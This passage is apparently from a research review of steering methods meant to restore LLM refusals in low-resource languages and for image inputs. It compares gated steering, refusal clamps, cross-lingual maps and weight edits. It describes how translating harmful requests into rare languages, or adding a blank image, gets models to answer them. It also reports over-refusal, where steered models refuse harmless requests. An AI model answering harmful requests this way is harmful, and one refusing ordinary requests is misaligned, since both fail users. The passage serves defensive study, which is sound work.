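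GPT-4o-mini classified each reply as a refusal or not. Averaged over Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 78.9% in medium-resource and 43.9% in low-resource ones. In the low-resource group, Gemma refused 70.3% of harmful prompts, Llama 32.5% and Qwen 28.8%. The models refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in these languages.

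To find out whether the models still represented harm, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction from prompts pooled across the ten high-resource languages. They chose the layer where ablating this direction reduced refusals most, which was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. They then measured how well scores along the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in each language. The *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

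Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, including some in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful prompts, and even the lowest AUCs were far above chance. The model failed to refuse in those low-refusal languages because harmful prompts scored lower there, as in the well-separated case of the worked example. When the researchers added the direction at increasing strengths, refusals in low-resource languages recovered, but they needed a larger addition to peak than in high-resource languages.

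### How the gate classifies a prompt

The simplest correction for low scores is to lower the threshold, which takes very little data. Setting it with one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language often improved classification noticeably. Using the same few examples to estimate a new direction, which consists of thousands of numbers instead of one, usually gave worse results.

The full gate is slightly more elaborate. It starts with a separate harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, scaled to length 1. Stacking the ten directions as the rows of a matrix and applying singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main axes of a set of vectors, gives a basis B of up to ten directions. The gate projects each prompt's hidden state onto this basis:

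z = Bᵀh

This turns thousands of numbers into ten. A logistic regression then combines them into one score:

g = w · z + c

The researchers fit the weights w and the constant c on 4,064 prompts, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from each high-resource language but only 32 of each kind from the target language. They then choose a threshold τ on the same prompts.

Keeping ten basis directions discards nothing, because ten vectors span at most ten dimensions. The gate therefore receives a prompt's position along every high-resource language's direction and learns how to weigh these positions. Average F1, a measure that penalizes both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, rose from 0.776 with one basis direction to 0.810 with ten, so most of the useful information evidently lies along the direction the languages share.

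### How the method changes the hidden state

If g is above τ, the method adds λu to the hidden state, where u is the pooled harmfulness direction. Otherwise, it ablates u. It sets λ from high-resource scores alone:

λ = 75th percentile of harmful scores − 25th percentile of harmless scores

In the worked example, English harmful prompts score 4 on average, harmless ones score 0, and the standard deviation is 1. The two percentiles are then about 4.7 and −0.7, so λ is about 5.3. A harmful prompt in the target language with a score of 2 moves to 7.3, far above the refusal point of 3. But a harmless prompt at −1 that the gate wrongly flags moves to 4.3, also above 3. With an addition this large, the method depends almost entirely on the gate to avoid over-refusal.

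The gate can also err by missing a harmful prompt. The method then ablates the direction, which can remove a refusal that the unmodified model would have given.

### The gate compared with CAST and AdaSteer

Aziz and colleagues compared their gate with two earlier methods that also adjust steering to the prompt. *CAST* (Conditional Activation Steering), by Lee and colleagues, uses one vector to detect prompts that need steering and another to change the model's behavior. It steers when the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the detection vector crosses a threshold. *AdaSteer*, by Zhao and colleagues, uses the prompt's last hidden state to compute how strongly to steer along each of two directions, one for rejection and one for harmfulness, rather than switching steering on or off.

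The researchers tested CAST and AdaSteer with their original training data and with the multilingual data used to train the gate. The table shows averages over three models and six low-resource languages. For CAST and AdaSteer with their original data, these are averages of the published results for each model and language.

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
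| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Gate, no target-language examples | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| Gate, 32 target-language examples per class | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST, original data | 60.3% | 29.5% | 30.9 |
| CAST, same data as the gate | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, original data | 60.9% | 31.5% | 29.4 |
| AdaSteer, same data as the gate | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

Neither earlier method beat the unmodified models on average, so the gate is best judged by its gain of about 20 points over no intervention. AdaSteer's score of 6.8 is weak evidence about the original method, because the adaptation to the new data probably went wrong. AdaSteer made Llama refuse 88% of harmless prompts with the new data, compared with 15% with the original data.

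The gate's benefit also varies a good deal by model:

| Model | Selectivity without intervention | Gate, no target examples | Gate, 32 target examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Training the gate only on high-resource languages brings most of the improvement for Qwen and Gemma but makes Llama less safe. In Khmer, for example, Llama refused 44.8% of harmful prompts without intervention, 25.3% with this gate, and 58.2% with a gate trained on data that included Khmer. The likely reason is that the first gate classed many harmful Khmer prompts as harmless, and the method then ablated their remaining harmfulness signal. Leaving unflagged prompts unchanged would be safer in untested languages, but the method would no longer correct existing over-refusal.

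Examples from another language sometimes work nearly as well as examples from the target language. On Gemma, a gate given examples from one low-resource language worked about as well on the other five (average F1 of 0.908) as on that language itself (0.912). On Llama, the model that most needs target-language examples, examples from another language were the poorest substitute, and F1 fell from 0.804 on the same language to 0.628 on the others.

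Yoruba is unusual because the models refuse many harmless prompts in it even without intervention, 39.8% for Qwen and 30.4% for Gemma. The gate doubled Qwen's refusals of harmful Yoruba prompts, from 43.5% to 87.2%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones to 48.6%, which would make the model hard to use for ordinary tasks in Yoruba. Leaving Yoruba out raises the gate's average selectivity from 54.5 to 56.9.

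### Harmful prompts that still get answers

Even with target-language examples, Llama answered 52% of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages, Qwen 37% and Gemma 9%. Nearly all of Gemma's failures were prompts that the gate had missed, while most of Qwen's came after the method had added the direction. Llama's were split about evenly between the two. In the extreme case of Amharic on Qwen, the gate flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts, but the model still answered more than half of all harmful prompts after the method had added the direction.

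A test on *IndoSafety*, a benchmark in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited, shows how much a better gate could help. The researchers compared their gate with simply adding the direction to every harmful prompt, which is what a perfect gate would do:

| Model | Harmful refused, no intervention | With the gate | Direction added to every harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
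| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 68.1% | 71.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.9% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.2% | 60.4% | 62.4% |

The gate comes within four points of the best possible result on all three models. Even with that best result, Qwen and Llama would still answer more than a quarter of harmful requests, so better classification would not fix the problem. A larger addition might help. The method uses the same λ for every language, even though the researchers found in their own experiment that low-resource languages need more of the direction.

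### Whether harm is missing or unused

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. Aziz and colleagues argue that models usually represent the harm but fail to act on it.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures, because silhouette scores depend on the whole hidden state and the AUC on a single direction. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts differ by 3 units along one direction and not at all along 99 others, and that prompts in each group vary with a standard deviation of 1 along all 100. Two prompts from the same group are then about √200 = 14.1 apart, and two from different groups about √209 = 14.5 apart:

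silhouette ≈ (14.5 − 14.1) / 14.5 ≈ 0.02

AUC ≈ 0.98

A single threshold along the right direction would classify most prompts correctly, even though the silhouette score suggests that the groups are thoroughly mixed. The score is misleading because variation along the other 99 directions, which encode topic, wording and other features, outweighs the separation along that one.

Neither measure accounts for the model's refusal threshold. If every score in a language fell by 5, the silhouette score and the AUC would stay the same while refusals dropped sharply. A language can therefore have a decent silhouette score and almost no refusals, as Yoruba does on Llama. Yoruba's silhouette score also varies widely across models. Wang and colleagues reported 0.29 on Qwen2.5-7B, but Ivanova found 0.09 on the 14-billion-parameter version.

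The AUC is the better guide for steering because the method moves prompts along one direction. However, an AUC of 0.85 indicates only moderate separation. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, their averages are only about 1.5 standard deviations apart. The best threshold would then give a selectivity of 54 points, even if the model's refusals followed the score exactly. An AUC of 0.95 would allow 76 points. So in a language near 0.85, overlap between the groups can still cause many failures, as Wang and colleagues suggest.

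The interventions provide better evidence that the hidden states contain information about harm that goes unused. The gate raised refusals of harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose by less than 3 points. This would be impossible if the hidden states contained no information about which prompts were harmful. Aziz and colleagues conclude cautiously that a complete absence of this information cannot explain many of the failures. Their title makes the stronger claim that the failures are not representation failures, but most of Gemma's remaining failures are prompts that the gate could not identify as harmful.

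*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* conflicts more directly with these results. For Swahili and Amharic on Qwen2.5, the retained share of the English refusal vector was slightly negative, so harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. This is hard to reconcile with AUCs far above chance for the same languages in Qwen. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because one study used layer 16 and the other layer 15.

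The prompts are a more plausible reason. PolyRefuse takes its harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so they differ in topic and style as well as in harm. A direction can therefore separate them partly by topic, such as criminal instructions versus everyday chores. The other study translated a different set of harmful questions into each language and had native speakers correct them. *Minionese*, which pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar wording, also found almost no separation in the rarest languages. In the IndoSafety test, the gate missed only about 5% of the harmful prompts, but this only partly answers the objection because the harmless test prompts came from PolyRefuse.

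*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* describes a case in which Mistral answered a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. The researchers take this as a sign that the model understood the request but did not connect it to refusal. On that account, the model represents harm, but not along the English direction, so a gate built from English hidden states would miss it. Running the gate on matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts written by native speakers could settle the question.

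### Setting a minimum score instead

Godwin Faruna, an independent researcher, uses a simpler rule in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*. The method takes a direction u from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts and raises every hidden state at one layer to a minimum score α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h · u)u

If the score is already above α, the method changes nothing. Otherwise, it adds just enough of u to raise the score to α. This *clamp* needs no target-language data or classifier, and it automatically adds more of u for languages with especially low scores.

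However, the clamp has a serious weakness. In the worked example, a typical harmful prompt in the well-separated language scores 2 and a typical harmless one scores −1. Clamping with α at 3.5 gives both a score of 3.5, which erases their difference along the one direction known to separate them. A fixed addition would have kept them three points apart. After clamping, later layers can distinguish the prompts only by using other parts of the hidden state.

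Faruna tested the clamp in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, Igala, Swahili and Arabic. Igala is a language of north-central Nigeria with over two million speakers. In the best results, the clamp raised Llama-3.1-70B's refusal rate for harmful prompts by 100 percentage points in Yoruba and Igala, 99 in Igbo and 96 in Hausa. It raised Mistral-7B's rate by 75 points in Igala, while the model refused only 6% of harmless prompts.

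The results for Qwen2.5-7B are much more uneven. The abstract says that harmless refusals stayed below 8% on Mistral and Qwen, but the paper's full results for Qwen show otherwise. At the strongest setting, α = 70, they were as follows:

| Language | Harmful refused before | Harmful refused after | Harmless refused after | Selectivity after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% | 50 |
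| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% | 45 |
| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% | 12 |
| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% | 5 |
| Swahili | 2% | 13% | 12% | 1 |
| Arabic | 11% | 1% | 0% | 1 |

The clamp works well in Igbo and Igala. It works less well in Hausa, where refusals rise by 51 points but the model also refuses half of all harmless requests.

The clamp failed on Llama-3-8B, which refused every harmless prompt in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Swahili, 98% in Hausa and 96% in Arabic. This casts doubt on the perfect results for the 70-billion-parameter model. Faruna did not test that model on harmless prompts, so it may have been refusing everything too. Faruna cites "near-zero" *KL divergence* as evidence that the larger model kept its abilities. KL divergence here measures how much steering changes the model's next-token probabilities. But the reported values for Yoruba and Igala are 3.53 and 2.58, both above the paper's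 limit of 2.5.

The evidence on general ability has similar gaps. The paper states that accuracy on MMLU fell by no more than 0.35 percentage points at any effective strength, but its results show a drop of 0.98 points for Mistral at a strength of 2, far below the strength of 25 that gave the best safety results. For Qwen, Faruna measured accuracy only up to a strength of 40, but the best safety results came at 70. No accuracy figures exist for the steered 70-billion-parameter model.

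To fix the collapse on Llama-3-8B, Faruna replaced the difference-of-means direction with one sparse-autoencoder feature that was active on harmful English prompts but not on harmless ones. This changed the model's output probabilities less, and refusals of harmful prompts still rose by 70 points in Igbo and 62 in Igala, but by only 6 in Yoruba. The change in probabilities, measured by KL divergence, was 2.35 in Igbo and 1.35 in Igala, though Faruna says it stayed below 1 and argues that this was too small for the model to have started refusing everything. Faruna did not measure refusals of harmless prompts for this version. In other research, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that amplifying refusal features made models more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered their performance on several benchmarks, even with safe inputs.

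### The failure in Arabic

Faruna reports that the clamp failed in Arabic on every model and at every strength, and advises against using it for that language. Faruna suggests it failed because Arabic safety representations lie in a different region of the hidden state. But the paper also reports that the difference-of-means clamp raised Arabic refusals on Llama-3-8B by 21 points, which contradicts the claim that it failed on every model. That gain is itself inconsistent with the model's reported starting refusal rate of 90% in Arabic, since the two add up to 111%. The same problem affects Igbo, Swahili and Hausa on this model, so at least some of the starting rates or gains must be wrong or come from runs that are not comparable.

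The geometric explanation also fits poorly with the paper's measurements. Faruna measured the distance between the average hidden state for harmful prompts in each language and the English average, using 1 minus the cosine similarity. The distance was 0.90 for Arabic but 0.95 for Yoruba and Swahili, where the clamp increased refusals.

A measurement error is at least as likely. In Faruna's tests, the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B refused 11% of harmful Arabic prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the same model refused 84%, and Aziz and colleagues found 82.5%. The prompts differed, but a gap this large suggests that Faruna's procedure missed many Arabic refusals. Faruna's unusually strong penalty for repeating words may also have distorted the replies. Wang and colleagues also found that the English vector controlled refusal well in almost every language they tested, including Arabic.

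### Why studies count refusals differently

Such disagreements affect the whole literature, since every claim about a repair depends on a person or program deciding which replies are refusals. The table compares three counts for the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, from Aziz and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Faruna, in that order.

| Harmful prompts | GPT-4o-mini | WildGuard on translated replies | Clamp study |
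|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 82.5% refused | 84% refused | 11% refused |
| Yoruba | 43.5% refused | 26% refused | 1% refused |
| Swahili | 23% refused | not tested | 2% refused |

The first two counts nearly agree in Arabic but differ by 17 points in Yoruba. The Yoruba gap is 23 points for Gemma (67% refused according to GPT-4o-mini, 43% according to WildGuard) but only 4 points for Llama.

Translation probably accounts for some of this. WildGuard may miss a clumsy Yoruba refusal after machine translation. GPT-4o-mini classified the replies in the original language, with instructions to count a reply as a refusal if it avoids the request or offers only a safe alternative.

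GPT-4o-mini also tends to label too many replies as refusals. Aziz and colleagues had human annotators check 600 of its labels in the six low-resource languages, and the annotators agreed with 92.5% of them but rejected 32 of the 146 refusal labels. In Yoruba, agreement was 91%, so errors of this kind can probably explain only part of the gap on Gemma. The annotators relied on machine translations of the replies, which makes the check less independent than it looks.

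Some replies are hard to classify on any definition, such as when a model answers a Yoruba request by saying that it doesn't understand the language. Faruna checked 128 replies by hand and found that most of the apparent refusals from the smaller models were of this type, but that 92% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine. A confused reply contains no dangerous help, but it doesn't show that the method restored a safety mechanism. Such replies might also explain why Qwen and Gemma seem to refuse so many harmless Yoruba prompts.

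*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* avoids judges on the grounds that they are unreliable in such languages. It instead measures the probability that a model will produce one of several standard refusal phrases, and reports an average of about 1%. This method has the opposite bias, because it misses refusals that use unexpected words or another language.

The problem also affects widely spoken languages such as Korean. Aziz and colleagues had two safety classifiers, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, label replies that GPT-4o-mini had also judged. Llama's refusal rate on harmful Korean prompts was 50.5% by GPT-4o-mini's labels, 57.5% by Qwen3Guard's and 95.6% by PolyGuard's. Wang and colleagues, using WildGuard, had found 70.8% for the same model.

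Such differences between judges can change the apparent size of the safety gap. For Qwen in Swahili, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala, Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o-mini gave about the same average refusal rate on harmful prompts, but Qwen3Guard's rate on harmless prompts was 12 percentage points higher. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to Qwen3Guard would therefore cut Qwen's average selectivity in those languages from 22 points to about 11 before any intervention.

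## Mapping the whole hidden state from one language to another

The methods covered so far change a hidden state along one or a few directions, whereas INCLINE predicts the whole English state and blends it into the model's actual state. It was the first method to apply this idea while a model is running. INCLINE and its successors usually raise accuracy by a few points, often less than translating the question into English does. No study appears to have measured how such a mapping affects refusals, so the case for using one for safety rests on inference and on one experiment with a related method.

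### How INCLINE fits its map

Wang and colleagues (not the group behind PolyRefuse) took most of INCLINE's 500 sentence pairs per language from News Commentary, a collection of translated newspaper commentary, and the rest from matched web pages. They recorded the last token's hidden state in every layer for both sentences in each pair.

Let xᵢ be the state for the i-th sentence in the target language and yᵢ the state for its English translation. At each layer, INCLINE looks for the matrix W that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

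E(W) = Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero:

2 Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ = 0

Here xᵢᵀ is xᵢ written as a row, so xᵢxᵢᵀ is a square table of products. Rearranging gives

W Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

W = (Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ)(Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The paper's version of this formula is correct only if the states are rows, in which case it gives the transpose of the same map.

INCLINE adds αWh at every layer but only at the last token of a new prompt. The earlier tokens keep their own states, so later layers can still use the original wording. Fitting the matrices took 172 seconds, and each answer took 12% longer.

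### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that a hidden state holds only two numbers, the first of which is the harmfulness score, and that there are two sentence pairs:

(1, 0) in the target language matches (2, 0) in English

(0, 2) in the target language matches (1, 2) in English

The formula then gives this map:

predicted first number = 2 × first + 0.5 × second

predicted second number = second

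A harmful prompt at (2, 1) has a predicted English state of (4.5, 1). With α = 0.5, its new state is (2, 1) + 0.5 × (4.5, 1) = (4.25, 1.5), so its score passes the refusal point of 3 from the earlier example. A harmless prompt at (−1, 1) moves to (−1.75, 1.5). The map moves the two prompts' scores in opposite directions, which adding a fixed vector cannot do. But it also doubles the scatter of the scores, so groups that overlap will still overlap.

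Without the second pair, any map that sends (1, 0) to (2, 0) fits the remaining pair perfectly, whatever it does with the second number. One such map adds ten times the second number to the first, which gives the harmless prompt a predicted English score of 8.

### Too few sentences for the size of the map

INCLINE has the same problem on a much larger scale. Its main model, BLOOMZ-7B1, has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so each W has about 16.8 million entries, but 500 sentence pairs give only about 2 million equations. The matrix Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ therefore has no inverse, and infinitely many maps fit the data.

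The two standard solutions are *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty for large entries in W, and the *pseudoinverse*, which gives the smallest matrix that fits. The main text of the paper mentions neither, and the version that Wang and colleagues published at the ACL conference in 2025 includes the same formula without explaining how they computed the inverse.

With either solution, W maps to zero any part of a hidden state that is orthogonal to all 500 training states. Because INCLINE adds Wh to the original state instead of replacing it, that part would stay unchanged. This may be why the method does little damage despite so little training data, though the researchers do not discuss it.

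Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, show how much the choice of map can matter. They asked eight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, whether claims were true or false in English and seven other languages. Their method, RoSh, moves the average target-language state to the English average and allows only a rotation R around it:

h′ = R(h − average target state) + average English state

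A rotation preserves all distances, so it cannot stretch or discard anything. The researchers fitted it on 750 pairs of claims at up to three layers. They refitted after each correction because a change at one layer alters the states that reach the next.

Outside English, the models' answers separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.820 without intervention, 0.853 with the rotation and 0.786 with an unrestricted least-squares map fitted on the same pairs. The unrestricted map did worse than no intervention, which is a strong reason to restrict such a map, although this doesn't directly test INCLINE, which adds the mapped state to the original one.

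The best restriction probably depends on the goal. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared maps between separately trained models for 36 language pairs. A ridge map predicted the other language's states with less error in every pair, but a rotation was better at picking out the matching sentence. Neither measure shows which map would best restore refusals.

### Accuracy compared with translation

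The INCLINE paper also tested BLOOMZ on questions that Google Translate had translated into English. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over languages.

| Task | No intervention | INCLINE | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (causes and effects) | 61.62 | 65.22 | 73.31 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.96 | 79.92 | 76.63 |
| XWinograd (ambiguous references) | 57.05 | 59.35 | 57.63 |
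| XCSQA (common sense) | 47.35 | 48.45 | 58.52 |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 46.48 | 48.12 | 50.72 |
| MZsRE (factual questions) | 39.96 | 43.22 | 73.56 |
| MGSM (school mathematics, on a different model) | 39.35 | 42.85 | 46.70 |

INCLINE improves results on every task but beats translation on only two, and each of those wins depends on a single language. On XStoryCloze, BLOOMZ scored 76.4% on the original Hindi questions but 50.7% on the translated ones, about what it would get by guessing between two endings. Without Hindi, translation would beat INCLINE by 81.0% to 79.7%. Translation lowered accuracy in the same way on the Chinese questions in XWinograd, and without Chinese it would beat INCLINE by 59.1% to 58.3%.

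The map falls furthest behind translation in languages that BLOOMZ was not trained on. On XCOPA, it averaged 56.1% in those languages, compared with 73.1% for translation. In languages that BLOOMZ had seen, the two were within a point of each other. This is discouraging for safety, since rarer languages generally most need a repair.

### One learned vector per language

A simpler alternative is to add one vector per language. In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025) add a learned vector v to every token's hidden state at one layer. They train v in two ways. The first minimizes the squared distance between x + v and y, so the best v is the average difference between the English and target-language states. The second adjusts v so that the model assigns more probability to English responses and less to responses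 in the target language.

The second version usually worked better. On Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, it beat Google Translate on four of five tasks, including MGSM (38.6% against 37.6%) and XCOPA (86.1% against 83.9%). On Llama-2-7B, it beat Google Translate on only two of five.

Adding the vectors to English prompts hurt performance. The Japanese vector, for example, cut Llama-2's accuracy on English mathematics questions from 32.0% to 24.8%. A system would therefore have to identify the language of a prompt before steering. The vectors also worked less well when the test material differed from the training material. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed vector cannot capture the full relationship between two languages.

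The RoSh experiments give a rough idea of how much of the gain is lost by using only a vector. Moving the average alone achieved 43% of the method's total gain, and rotation alone achieved 74%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the two effects overlap.

### One map for many languages

INCLINE needs a separate set of matrices for each language. Sun and Moens (2026), in *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion*, merge them. Their method (CIF) first fits a least-squares map for each language from 500 sentence pairs and subtracts the identity matrix I, which leaves only the change that the map makes:

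D = W − I

It then averages D over all languages, discards up to two languages whose D lies farthest from that average, and averages the rest. The result is one matrix D* per layer for every language:

h′ = h + αD*h

Sun and Moens tested CIF on Qwen2.5-7B, BLOOMZ-7B1, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their translation baseline used a small version of NLLB, an open translation model, and was probably weaker than one using Google Translate. The scores below are averages over the four models. The last two tasks are translation into English, scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

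| Task | No intervention | INCLINE | CIF | NLLB translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 53.17 | 53.98 | 57.36 | 59.41 |
| XStoryCloze | 81.39 | 81.15 | 82.76 | 76.29 |
| XWinograd | 43.61 | 46.85 | 48.73 | 52.45 |
| XCSR (common sense) | 39.12 | 38.60 | 40.19 | 44.02 |
| XNLI | 56.06 | 58.52 | 60.32 | 49.49 |
| MZsRE | 39.98 | 40.62 | 41.14 | 42.81 |
| WMT23 | 39.57 | 42.02 | 42.70 | 23.60 |
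| FLORES | 38.45 | 39.70 | 40.92 | 32.81 |

CIF beats INCLINE on every task, by 1.6 points on average. INCLINE also gains much less on XCOPA in Sun and Moens's tests than in its own paper (0.8 points instead of 3.6). The two studies used different models and scoring, and the INCLINE paper also chose α separately for each language, while Sun and Moens required one value for all of them.

A shared map can work in a language that wasn't used to make it. Sun and Moens made one without Tamil, and it still raised the Tamil XCOPA score from 52.8 to 54.2. This would be useful for languages with little translated text.

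But some languages did worse despite the average gains. CIF's translation score was 3.2 points lower than INCLINE's for Chinese on FLORES and 3.7 points lower for Russian on WMT23. On XCSR, the paper lists seven languages that gained between 4 and 12 points each. Since the overall gain was only 1.6 points, the other languages must have lost roughly 6 points each, unless the figures come from different runs.

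### Whether the gains come from English

For Chinese on XStoryCloze, INCLINE worked best with a negative α, which subtracts the predicted English state. But if these methods work by making hidden states more like English ones, α should be positive. The researchers suggest that the sign depends on how closely a language is related to English, but this doesn't explain why moving away from the English state would help.

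CIF's results raise the same doubt. Its average XCOPA score was 55.5 with α = −1 and 54.5 with α = 1. Both beat the score without intervention, so some of the gain on this task must come from something other than English knowledge. The results for translation into English fit the intended explanation better, with a WMT23 score of 42.2 at α = 0.4 and 32.4 at α = −1.

RoSh provides cleaner evidence that it matters whether the paired claims have the same meaning. When Ahmad and colleagues shuffled the pairs, matching each claim with the wrong English one, the AUC fell from 0.853 to 0.621. Safety tests of a map should include a similar control, because a model may stop giving harmful answers simply because the map disrupted it.

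### What a full map could add to safety

A full map's main advantage is that it could work where the English direction doesn't separate harmful from harmless prompts. If a model represented harm in Yoruba at right angles to the English direction, a suitable map could turn the Yoruba direction onto the English one. RoSh seems to do something like this for truth. In Arabic, Llama-3B's answers separated true from false claims no better than chance (AUC 0.523), but a classifier on its hidden states reached 0.871. After the rotation, the model's own answers reached 0.841.

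A full map applied at every layer might carry over both the harmfulness score and the change in the hidden state that accompanies refusal. Kompella and Mahajan found that in Sarvam-30B this change is nearly at right angles to the harm direction and grows much larger in later layers.

Both advantages are inferences from work on other tasks or on a single model. They also matter less if Aziz and colleagues are right that harmful prompts in rare languages mostly score too low along a direction that still separates them from harmless ones. In that case, adding that direction is enough.

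Ahmad and colleagues also estimate that slightly more than half of the language gap in judging claims comes from weaker representations outside English, which a rotation cannot fix. They attribute the rest, which a rotation could repair, to the model's failure to use what it represents.

### What a full map could get wrong

The most serious risk comes from fitting the map on ordinary sentences. In the least-squares formula, every predicted state Wh is a weighted sum of the 500 English training states. If these come from newspaper commentary that no model would refuse to discuss, they contain little refusal signal for the map to reproduce. If the training sentences hardly vary along the refusal direction, errors along it also add almost nothing to the fitting loss. INCLINE also records states at the end of plain sentences, whereas chat models tend to show refusal most clearly at the template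 tokens after an instruction.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of sentences for fitting the map matters. On FLORES, INCLINE raised the average BLEU score from 46.1 to 48.2 with random news sentences and to 50.9 with professionally translated ones. The researchers credit the quality of the translations, but the professionally translated sentences came from FLORES's own development set, so their similarity to the test may also have helped. For safety, it would make sense to fit the map on harmful and harmless requests paired with their translations.

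A map could also carry over English failures. If a jailbreak works in English, a perfect map would reproduce the state that leads to the harmful answer. It would also reproduce English over-refusal. If the map pulls too strongly toward English, the model might lose track of the language it should answer in, or of names and local meanings that English expresses poorly. Sun and Moens suspect a loss of this kind in their Chinese translations. Changing only the last token limits the damage, but nobody has measured how much remains in answers to safety-relevant prompts.

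### The nearest safety experiment

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, come closest to testing a full map for safety. They fit a linear map on harmful prompts, but build it permanently into the model's weights. It also covers only "safety neurons", which respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. For these neurons, they look for a weight change C that minimizes

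‖XC − G‖² + γ‖SC‖² + λ‖C‖²

The rows of X are the neurons' inputs for harmful prompts in less-resourced languages, and G is the gap between the neurons' current values and their values for English. The second term penalizes any effect on harmless prompts, whose inputs form S. The third term is a ridge penalty, which INCLINE's formula lacks.

The researchers tested the edited models on 313 harmful prompts per language and counted the unsafe answers:

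| Language | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | Llama-3.2-1B before | Llama-3.2-1B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Chinese | 12 | 5 | 61 | 27 |
| Vietnamese | 21 | 6 | 31 | 4 |
| Japanese | 39 | 9 | 149 | 81 |
| Bengali | 98 | 60 | 179 | 144 |
| Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 109 | 115 |

The edit helps in nearly every case, but it helps least in Bengali and Hebrew, where Qwen gave the most unsafe answers before the edit. Accuracy in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed for these two models. However, Liang and colleagues did not report how often the edited models refused harmless requests, so it is unknown whether the edit also made them refuse more of those.

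They also limited the *rank* of C, the number of independent directions along which it can act. On Llama-3.2-1B, the share of unsafe answers fell from 28.3% to 15.4% with a rank of 4, and to 16.2% with a rank of 512. Using 4 directions thus improved safety about as much as using 512, which weakens the case for mapping the whole hidden state.

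## Correcting the shift that images cause

Researchers working on image inputs have an advantage over those working on rare languages because they can remove the image from a prompt, or replace it with a caption, and measure directly how the hidden state changes. The methods CMRM (2024) and ShiftDC (early 2025) subtract part of that change. They reduced harmful answers from the vision-language models of the time, mainly LLaVA-1.5 (2023). But in many newer models, images hardly weaken refusals, and in some they make the model refuse more.

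### How an image reaches the text model

In a vision-language model such as LLaVA, an image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network called a projector then converts each list to the length of the text model's hidden states. The text model processes the converted lists, called *visual tokens*, along with the tokens of the written request.

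Unlike text tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary, visual tokens can take any value and usually match no word. The model's layers mix them into the hidden states of later tokens, including the last token of the prompt. Even a blank image, which contains no information about the request, adds hundreds of visual tokens. These can move the last token's hidden state outside the region where safety training produced refusals.

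*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters. The study used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless photograph that the model doesn't need in order to answer. The table gives the share of answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as unsafe.

| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
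|---|---|---|---|
| Request with its photograph | 61.53% | 31.80% | 57.09% |
| Request with a blank image | 56.87% | 38.51% | 52.36% |
| Request with a caption instead | 5.52% | 1.25% | 5.32% |
| Request alone | 1.91% | 0.68% | 4.13% |

A blank image does about as much damage as a photograph, so the content of the picture matters little here. The low rates in the last row also show that the safety training survived when developers attached the image module, but it doesn't take effect when an image is present.

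### CMRM and the effect of a blank image

Liu and colleagues assume that an image both adds visual information to the hidden state and displaces it in a way that weakens refusal. A blank image should cause only the displacement:

b = h (request + blank image) − h (request)

Their method, *CMRM* (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation), subtracts this displacement from the last token's state at every layer:

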